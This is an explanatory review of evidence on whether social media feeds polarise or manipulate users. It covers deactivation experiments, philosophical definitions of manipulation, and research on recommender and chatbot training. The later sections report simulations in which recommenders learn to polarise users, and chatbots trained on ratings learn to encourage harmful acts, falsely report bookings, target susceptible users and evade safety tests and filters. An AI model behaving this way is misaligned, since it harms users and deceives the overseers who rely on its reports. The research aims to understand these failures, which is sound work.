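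In 2020 some of the same researchers ran a much larger version with Meta. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers could rule out all but tiny effects on whether people thought the election was legitimate.

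Leaving Facebook did change what people knew. Those who left were about 0.1 standard deviations worse at recognising recent news, but less likely to believe three false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots. Their overall gain in telling true claims from false ones was too small to be sure of. They also posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but voted at the same rate. A companion paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), reports that mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram.

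The French experiment had similar results. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about half of 2,246 Facebook users to leave the platform in exchange for €80. Leaving made no difference to how they felt about rival parties, or about fellow citizens with a North African or other African immigrant background. But midway through, only 38% of those whom the researchers had simply paid to leave reported staying off the feed entirely, so a complete break could have a larger effect than the researchers measured.

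In *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, Zengin describes another experiment, conducted before the 2024 US election. Researchers assigned 4,971 people, of whom 4,278 provided data, and paid half to deactivate Facebook for two weeks. They found little evidence that Facebook drastically damages society. They also encouraged half of the participants to install an app that offered politically balanced daily news, which also had mostly null effects. Zengin argues that researchers too often treat ordinary people as passive users rather than active agents.

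Arceneaux and colleagues describe an unusual result from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where people gave up Facebook for the week around 11 July 2019. On 11 July the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide of 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. People who left Facebook became more polarised against other ethnic groups, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other groups express contrition, while those who left spent the week sharing memories of atrocities with people from their own group.

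That explanation is a guess, but the result is a reminder that all these experiments compare Facebook with whatever people do instead, which in Bosnia may have been worse. In the 2020 study, people who gave up Facebook spent about a quarter of the freed time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, so the treatment included more use of other social media.

When Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the earlier deactivation studies with their own, they found an average effect on polarisation of about zero. News knowledge fell by 0.09 standard deviations and well-being rose by 0.05. The polarisation result needs careful interpretation because it averages a fall in one country with a rise in another. A larger test is under way. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries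 cut their social media use for two weeks during 2026, and to measure their attitudes to other groups.

### False beliefs and YouTube's "rabbit hole"

Critics make a more specific accusation against YouTube, that its recommendations gradually lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" from ordinary videos to extreme ones. If this happened on a large scale, heavy viewing should make people believe more falsehoods.

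Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tested whether people became worse at telling true claims from false ones after a period of heavier social media use. They studied two groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the Covid-19 pandemic, and tracked what over 1,600 people did on their phones and computers. Every few weeks they asked participants to judge a new set of true and false claims that had been circulating widely. Because the same people answered repeatedly, the researchers could measure changes in each person's accuracy.

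They found no such decline for YouTube, Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. People who reported watching more YouTube did slightly better, but that link was not significant in the tracking data, which measure use more accurately than self-reports.

This is evidence against a large, general effect on belief, but only indirect evidence about rabbit holes. Someone who spends an extra hour on football highlights looks the same in these data as someone who spends it on conspiracy videos. To test for rabbit holes directly, researchers have to follow the recommendations from one video to the next and compare them with what viewers would have picked anyway. Li and colleagues also accept that a small number of people consume a disproportionate share of false information, and that the results might differ for them.

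### Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook changed its ranking for everyone while the 2020 experiments were still running. According to University College Dublin, Meta introduced 63 "break glass" measures around the start of November to make untrustworthy election news less visible.

Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's emergency changes to its ranked feed undermine part of the chronological-feed study. The study's comparison group used the ranked feed, which included those changes for much of the experiment. The study found less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so a reader could easily conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. The critics estimate that the emergency changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according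 to Courthouse News.

*Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial about the dispute. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, editor-in-chief Holden Thorp said no correction was warranted but readers of the paper should know about the concerns. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing.

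The critics are right about misinformation. The comparison describes Facebook's ranking during a few unusual weeks and should not be treated as typical. The timing also somewhat weakens the null result on attitudes, since the ordinary ranked feed might have differed from the chronological one in more harmful ways. But it can't account for the rest of the evidence. The 2020 deactivation experiment also found little effect on polarisation, and it barely overlapped with the emergency measures because participants returned to Facebook on 4 November.

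### Years of use, weeks away

A broader objection is that these experiments started far too late. Most participants had used Facebook for years. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare them to people who have studied a language for years on the Duolingo app. If researchers asked them to stop for a week, they would still speak the language at the end of it, and it would be silly to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Hostility that someone has built up over a decade on Facebook may not fade in six weeks either. (The researchers behind a later experiment on X offered a similar explanation for Meta's null results, according to PsyPost (2026).)

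Nyhan and colleagues accept that their experiment can't capture the cumulative effect of years of use. But if Facebook had gradually hardened people's attitudes, one might expect newer users to respond differently from longtime users, and the researchers found no difference by how long people had been on the platform. This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because by 2020 even a newcomer to Facebook had lived for years among people who used it. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, say they don't know why attitudes didn't change, and they list the experiment's short duration and the platforms' long history among the possible reasons.

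### One person's feed in everyone else's network

The experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals but not their friends' feeds. Someone with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. The experiments in effect tested what happens when one person opts out, but critics want to know what would happen if everybody did.

A Facebook message's effect on the people who see it can be much smaller than its total effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which 61 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote in the 2010 congressional elections. The message directly brought roughly 60,000 more people to the polls, and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of only the people who saw the message would have found less than a fifth of the total increase.

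Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such spillovers usually make experiments on individuals understate the effects of social media. They criticise the Meta papers for listing this as one limitation among several, and call it a fundamental barrier to drawing conclusions about society. They say that randomising whole networks of friends is difficult and expensive, but that platforms already do something similar when they test their own products.

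Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what news organisations cover, and that their experiment would not detect these changes.

The objection is weaker than it may seem. Spillovers can also reduce an effect or even reverse it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge, and the voting message spread only between close friends. The fact that an experiment might have missed a large effect is also not evidence that the effect exists.

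### How large could the total effect be?

In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham roughly estimated a national total from these individual results. The feed experiments found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Facebook's contribution looks trivial by comparison, but the experiments changed only part of the feed, for one person at a time, and for a few weeks before the surveys. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments would measure, and 20 times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the national increase.

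In the deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues note that affective polarisation has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. They estimate that leaving Facebook reduced it by 0.031 standard deviations, but this estimate is uncertain and the true effect may be zero. If the estimate is right, five extra weeks off Facebook undid about eighteen months of growth.

Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation, for reasons mostly unrelated to the experiments. Polarisation had been rising for at least two decades before social media arrived. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio still carry a great deal of partisan material, and other countries that adopted the same platforms show no consistent rise in polarisation.

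This evidence is the most persuasive part of the sceptics' case because it doesn't extrapolate from a few weeks' results. Given this evidence, it is hard to blame feeds for most of the long rise in American hostility. The evidence is much weaker for recent years because the comparison by internet use stops in 2012, before TikTok existed and several years before Facebook began to reward comments heavily.

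## The case that hidden influence is wrong even when its effects are small

The sceptics' evidence concerns how much feeds change people's attitudes. Many philosophers and lawyers think a feed can wrong its users without changing their attitudes, if it works by getting around their judgement. A tenant whose landlord secretly reads their letters has grounds for complaint even if the letters are dull and the landlord does nothing with them. Similarly, a feed could steer thousands of someone's small decisions about what to watch next without changing how they feel about the opposing political party.

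People who hold this view disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and so about which features of a feed they should object to.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which are both open. If a manager offers her staff overtime pay to work late, or threatens to fire anyone who refuses, they know what she is doing and decide how to respond. Manipulation takes away part of that decision, because people who don't know what is influencing them can't weigh it up or resist it.

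Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Manipulators usually exploit a vulnerability, such as a bias most people share or one person's loneliness, and are more effective when they target it closely. But the definition doesn't require them to exploit or target a vulnerability.

One of their examples concerns someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing. Suppose other friends quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, hoping she will come across them and stay sober. They have manipulated her, even though she ends up doing what she herself thinks best.

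Hidden influence can therefore be wrong without a bad outcome. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three writers accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but they think it does deeper harm to autonomy, people's ability to act for reasons they recognise as their own. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. So a company can wrong someone by manipulating them into a purchase, even if they would have made it anyway.

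Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation complicates the claim that effects are irrelevant. They call manipulation a "success concept" because an attempt counts only if it affects the target's decision-making. Outsiders can rarely establish that, so they judge "manipulative practices" instead, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. Critics can therefore condemn a practice without measuring its results, but they still need some idea of how it could influence people.

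Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a leaked Facebook document. An Australian newspaper reported in 2017 that it described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt insecure or worthless. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulative beyond doubt, but Facebook denied offering it. They are more lenient towards Uber's practice of queuing a driver's next ride before the current one ends. This pressures drivers to keep working, but they can see what is happening.

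### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often not hidden. He borrows one example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear". The guilt trip is obvious, but she still cancels. Susser and colleagues respond to cases like this by saying that the daughter was coerced if she couldn't resist, and simply acted on bad reasons if she could. Neither description fits very well, and most people would just call the father manipulative.

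Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view puts too much weight on the victim. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Customers would then share the responsibility for preventing manipulation, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public instead of regulating companies. The idea of manipulative practices answers much of this objection, since the salesman is still using such a practice when his flattery fails, but it doesn't help with the guilt trip, because nobody tried to hide that.

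Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they want a person to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing so. Because the carelessness concerns the method, a salesman who sincerely believes the car is ideal for the customer still manipulates him if he would have used the same flattery whether or not it showed the customer a reason to buy. Klenk applies this to the notifications in a meditation app, which are manipulative if the designers send them to keep people in the app and would have done so even if the notifications gave users no reason to meditate.

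Engagement-based ranking fits this description closely, since it promotes posts whether or not they give anyone a good reason to keep scrolling. But much ordinary selling fits it too, as does much of what parents say to small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulative influence isn't always wrong. On that view, calling a feed manipulative doesn't show that there is anything wrong with it.

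### The consumer's own choice

The legal scholar Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, thinks no single definition covers every case. One definition he finds useful describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Manipulation in this sense comes in degrees and can include open guilt trips as well as tricks. Many of his examples are about shopping, such as a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" but leaves out $90 in compulsory fees, or a supermarket that puts sugary snacks by the till to catch impulse buyers.

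*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) gives two objections to manipulation, and only the first applies regardless of the effects. Followers of Kant object that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, object that it replaces the choices of people who know their own circumstances with those of outsiders who don't. A hotel guest, for example, knows what a room by the beach is worth to her, but she can't use that knowledge if the price she sees leaves out $90.

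The welfarist objection to manipulation depends on its results. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein accepts that a smoker who desperately wants to quit might benefit a great deal from being manipulated. So anyone who thinks hidden influence is wrong even when it changes nothing has to rely on respect for persons, and that argument will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes.

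### Four tests for AI systems

All these accounts were written mainly with human manipulators in mind. The engineers who build a feed may not know what it has learned, let alone have intended it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose examining incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't claim that a system must meet all four tests, and they think nobody yet has a reliable way to measure them.

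A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If the diagram shows that the choice of video affects the user's mood, and that mood affects watch time, then a system rewarded for watch time has an incentive to influence mood. It may not act on that incentive, perhaps because it has too little data.

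Carroll and colleagues define intent by what a system does. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about whether the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. It separates systematic behaviour from accidents, such as a manipulative move that a system makes once while trying things out at random.

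Ashton adapted a definition of intent from criminal law that a machine might meet. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A feed that ranks by watch time comes close to intending that a user keep watching. It had hundreds of other videos to choose from, it records how long she watches, it predicted that time in advance, and its training rewards it for longer viewing. It may not meet the foresight condition, because predicting that she will watch is different from predicting that the video will cause her to stay. The same feed would not intend to make her sad unless it also tracked something like her mood.

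Another way to test for intent is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose a feed often shows cliffhangers late at night. Researchers could keep training it in a simulation where cliffhangers no longer keep people awake. If it switched to something else that kept them awake, that would be evidence that it was pursuing late-night viewing. If it kept showing cliffhangers, the effect on people's sleep was probably incidental.

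Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they noticed is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say they did. Even the engineers may not know what the system is doing. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good but sometimes misleading indicator.

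As with amplification, it is hard to choose a baseline for measuring harm. Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, but people's opinions would have changed somewhat with any other feed, or with none. Which changes are harmful is also a political question, particularly if a feed makes someone more left-wing or right-wing.

Researchers often resort to measuring the effects of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, but it measures changes in users' beliefs to test a tool that warns them about manipulation. This is a sensible way to find out whether the tool protects people, though it would miss any manipulation that left their beliefs unchanged.

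### Three cases

The accounts agree about crude tricks and disagree about feeds, as three invented cases show.

| Case | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Disrespect for reflective choice | The four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feed learns that a user lingers on sad videos | Only if someone meant to hide it | Yes | Depends on what he would choose on reflection | Incentive and covertness likely; intent and harm unclear |
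| A shop falsely says a coat is "almost sold out" | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless lies count separately | The shop supplies the incentive and intent; covert; harm likely |
| A user openly chose the feed and understands it | No | Yes, if its makers care only about engagement | Probably not, if changing it is easy | Not covert, so persuasion if she truly assents |

Suppose the user in the first case is a man whose wife has recently died. He lingers on videos about loss, and the system shows him more of them without anyone at the company knowing. The influence exploits a vulnerability and targets him personally, but Susser and colleagues also require that somebody meant to hide it. Attributing intent to the system doesn't meet this requirement, because it can aim to keep him watching without aiming to hide its influence. The verdict might change if an employee noticed the pattern and the company kept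 quiet, which is odd because nothing would have changed for the widower. Klenk's account avoids this problem because the company was already careless when it decided to rank videos by watch time.

Sunstein discusses a similar case, in which a platform's default videos keep people online although many of them would choose something else on reflection. But some grieving people do want sad videos and find them consoling. A platform could ask people what they want, and Carroll and colleagues suggest questions such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and whether they approve of a change after it has happened.

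Everyone objects to the false notice, and the remaining dispute is partly about whether to call it manipulation. Sunstein's preferred definition for law and policy treats lies and deception as separate wrongs, while Susser and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation. Suppose the shop ran an A/B test and found that the notice had sold no extra coats. Hardly anyone would think this excused the shop. This supports the view that an influence can be wrong without a measured effect, though some of the wrong surely lies in the falsehood itself, which a ranked feed need not contain.

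In Klenk's version of the third case, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the left and the media. Klenk thinks those radicals manipulate her, and leaves open whether the algorithm does too. On Susser and colleagues' account, her awareness means that she is not manipulated.

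Carroll and colleagues would ask whether the user meaningfully assents to the influence. If she does, it is persuasion, and if she is aware of it but doesn't assent, they call it coercion. "Coercion" seems wrong for an app she can close whenever she likes. But whether she assents is still a good question, because opening an app is not the same as agreeing to become more resentful. Someone who asks a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics has chosen the effect as well as the feed, so she has much less reason to complain.

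### Would ordinary editing count?

If every unseen influence is manipulation, the term covers most of public life and doesn't distinguish feeds from other influences. A newspaper's readers never see the stories its editor rejected, and few car buyers could say how much the glamorous couple in the advertisement influenced them.

Susser and colleagues reply that an influence isn't hidden just because people don't know all the details. People rely on reasonable assumptions about why things are as they are. Smokers who see a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet understand roughly why it is there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require the photographs, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. By this standard, ordinary editing is acceptable because readers know that editors select stories, but an advertisement disguised as a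 news article is not.

Whether a feed manipulates a user then depends on what that user assumes about it. The 2023 audit of Twitter found that its feed favoured political posts that users wanted less. A user who thought the feed showed what they wanted to see would be badly mistaken, but one who knew that it favoured whatever got reactions would not. So the same feed could manipulate one user and not another, and it would become less manipulative as the public learnt how ranking works, even if the company changed nothing.

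Personal targeting also distinguishes feeds from front pages, which are the same for every reader. But Susser and colleagues think targeting makes manipulation worse without being necessary for it, so a lack of targeting doesn't excuse mass advertising. They accept this implication and argue that people have tolerated manipulative advertising for too long.

Every shop needs a layout and every app needs default settings, so Sunstein doesn't count a default as manipulative if the company hides nothing and people can easily change it. He does think a supermarket designed to encourage impulse buying is manipulative. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he supports a moral right against manipulation but warns that a general legal right could be vague and far too broad. He would start by banning the worst practices.

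These replies explain why most editing is acceptable, but they don't clearly separate it from manipulation. The case against hidden influence is most convincing when someone deliberately conceals the influence, as with advertisements timed to a teenager's worst moments. It is weaker against ranking that users roughly understand. None of these accounts establishes how serious the wrong is, so a sceptic could accept that a feed manipulates people and still consider it a minor offence.

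### What happens when people find out

In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Sunstein recalls that the experiment caused widespread alarm because people saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings. He thinks people who discover they have been manipulated typically feel betrayed or used, and Susser and colleagues say they feel like puppets.

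People who discover a hidden influence could come to distrust more than the culprit. They learn that they had failed to notice it, which gives them reason to wonder what else they have missed. A shopper who catches one false "almost sold out" notice has reason to doubt the true ones, so the trick harms honest shops too. A user who learns that a feed selected friends' posts to keep the user scrolling may doubt that it gave a fair picture of those friends.

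This is an argument about how people might reasonably react, not a measured result. Public alarm over one experiment doesn't show that trust fell, and people may not care or may stop trusting only the company responsible. If the damage to trust comes from discovery, manipulation that nobody discovers does no such damage, yet people who make this argument consider it just as wrong.

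## Whether systems trained on human reactions learn to change people

A feed can get more clicks from someone by learning her preferences or by changing them. Nobody at the company has to choose to change them. If doing so raises the system's score, and training can connect the change with the higher score, the system may learn to do it through trial and error. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from simulations, where researchers know the users' preferences exactly and can track how they change.

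### The next click and the next twenty

A hypothetical user has no strong political views. She clicks on 40% of moderate items and 30% of partisan ones. Each partisan item she sees has a 20% chance of making her permanently partisan, after which she would click on 70% of partisan items. The feed will show her 20 items, one at a time.

A system that picks whatever she is most likely to click on now will always show moderate items and earn 20 × 0.4 = 8 clicks. Showing only partisan items earns fewer clicks at first and then many more.

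| Item | Chance she is already partisan | Expected clicks on this item | Total so far, partisan only | Total so far, moderate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.50 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.65 | 5.21 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.69 | 12.02 | 8.00 |

A user who was partisan from the start would give 20 × 0.7 = 14 clicks, and the feed gets about 2 fewer from this user because she takes time to change. So a short-sighted system shows moderate items and a far-sighted one shows partisan items, though both count only clicks. Showing one partisan item loses 0.1 clicks now and adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 clicks, on average, to each later item, so the system only has to look two items ahead for the gain to exceed the loss.

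Developers usually train far-sighted systems with reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the most reward over time. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Eating a power pellet earns few points, but it lets the player eat the ghosts afterwards, so a program can learn to seek out the pellets. In a feed, the reward is typically a click or a like, and the situation includes the user's opinion, which the program's actions can change.

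A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the next click counts. If the user in the example kept scrolling forever, making her partisan would increase the system's total discounted reward at any discount factor above 0.625.

The example's conclusion is built into its assumptions that partisan items convert people and that converts click more. It doesn't show whether a learning program would find such a strategy unaided, or whether real people behave this way.

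### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examined what strategies a recommender would learn. They use the term "user tampering" for a learned strategy of changing users' opinions so that the users are easier to engage later.

The argument starts with a causal diagram. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. A correct diagram therefore needs a variable for the opinions behind the clicks, even though the system never observes it. Since reading can change opinions, one path in the diagram runs from a recommendation to the user's later opinions, then to later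 clicks and the system's reward.

That path makes tampering possible, but a given system may never learn to use it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations couldn't affect opinions. (This resembles the test for intent in which researchers change an action's consequences and see whether the system adapts.)

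Their simulation had three news sources, on the left, centre and right, and five users. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Whenever the system showed a partisan user an article from the opposing side, that user became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The system made 30 recommendations to each user and earned a point per click. Its discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end counted for almost as much as one at the start.

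The researchers trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. For left-wing users, the resulting policy showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which by then got more clicks than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom no article could polarise in this simulation, got articles that matched their initial tastes. The policy followed the same phases with four users who had not been in the training.

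The system gained very little by this. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. This rule earned a similar number of clicks, though its random phase must have polarised a few users by accident. A company would presumably lose few clicks by giving up the tampering. But when the researchers retrained the system, it kept arriving at the same strategy, even though a safer one scored nearly as well.

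### Short-sighted learners that become far-sighted

Keeping a recommender short-sighted is an obvious precaution but harder than it sounds, according to Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users, either because people's interests change or because those who are hard to predict leave. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they worry that a seemingly harmless change to the training could lead the learner to start acting on it.

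One test is a game in which a player plays against its own previous move. A player that cooperates loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and the simplest learners almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when compared, so they were duplicated more often. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each copy still trained only on the current round. Q-learning failed the test in three runs out of five even without population-based training.

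The same thing happened on a simulated news site, where seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in it, and users came back less often if the top article didn't suit them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed people's interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests a weak system may look safe until someone improves it.

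Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its influence on users goes to another learner. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

Companies arguably run an outer loop of this sort by hand. Engineers test changes to a ranking system and keep the ones that raise time spent or return visits, so they could end up keeping a change that makes people easier to engage, even if the ranker predicts only the next click. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. The selection would be weaker than in population-based training, because engineers compare far fewer versions and can reject one for reasons other than its score.

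### Penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change people before releasing it. A platform already has records of what it showed users and what they chose. It can use these records to train a model of how tastes change, then simulate how the same users' tastes would change under a new system.

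The company also has to decide which changes count as bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by naming two outcomes that they consider fairly safe. In one, the user's tastes stay as they were. In the other, they change as they would if the user saw random items (the paper's "natural preference shift"). The system then gets full reward only for items that would also have suited the user in both cases.

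They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they developed certain tastes. The table shows how much engagement each system's items would have received.

| System | From users as they became | From users as they started | From users after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
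| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement, but the items it recommended would have been worthless to the same users before it changed them. The short-sighted system changed users in the same direction, but much less, so short-sightedness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised far-sighted system, a loss the paper describes as slight but no large platform would. A company still using the short-sighted system would lose only about 8%, so the penalty would be easier to introduce before long-horizon training than after it.

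In practice a company wouldn't know how its users' tastes really evolve, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise using only what their model had learned from the records. The model overestimated the unpenalised far-sighted system's total across the three measures, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. But its estimate for the penalised system was still much higher, at 15.15.

The weak point is the idea of a natural shift. A random feed is hardly natural, and this kind of penalty would also penalize a recommender for introducing someone to jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar difficulty with rewarding a system according to a fixed model of the user. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, the system would keep withholding political articles because its model of her is out of date.

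### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' ratings, much as they train a feed on clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated version until the ratings stopped improving.

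The experiments used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. In the third, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

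Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft. The booking assistant reported bookings it had not made, or tried to talk the customer out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, which made users much more likely to take it. The political chatbot, already prone to sycophancy, came to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

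Those results assume that every user rewards bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly in therapy. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most were independent-minded and rewarded sound advice, while a minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else good advice.

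This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which would falsely reassure a developer. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to discourage customers from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

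These experiments suggest that short-sighted training can be unsafe. A system can learn bad behaviour without any planning if people reward it immediately. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, and a better method might produce a different result.

But much of what the chatbots learned was how to win approval, which is different from changing people. The therapist and the political chatbot mostly told users what they already wanted to hear. The adviser is the clearest case of influence, because it changed what users did next. But Williams and colleagues admit that its set-up was unrealistic, since the simulated users always had a good experience after making the harmful choice.

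### How simulated people respond

None of these studies involved real users of a feed or chatbot. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small fraction of people to give this kind of feedback, which is easy to believe. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, with human participants, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating their answers. That study supports the claim about winning approval, but it isn't evidence that a feed can change someone's political views.

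The simulations' results depend on how people are assumed to respond to what they read, and different simulations use opposite assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that reading articles from the other side strengthens people's existing views. In most closed-loop models, which simulate a feed and its users influencing each other, people drift towards whatever they see.

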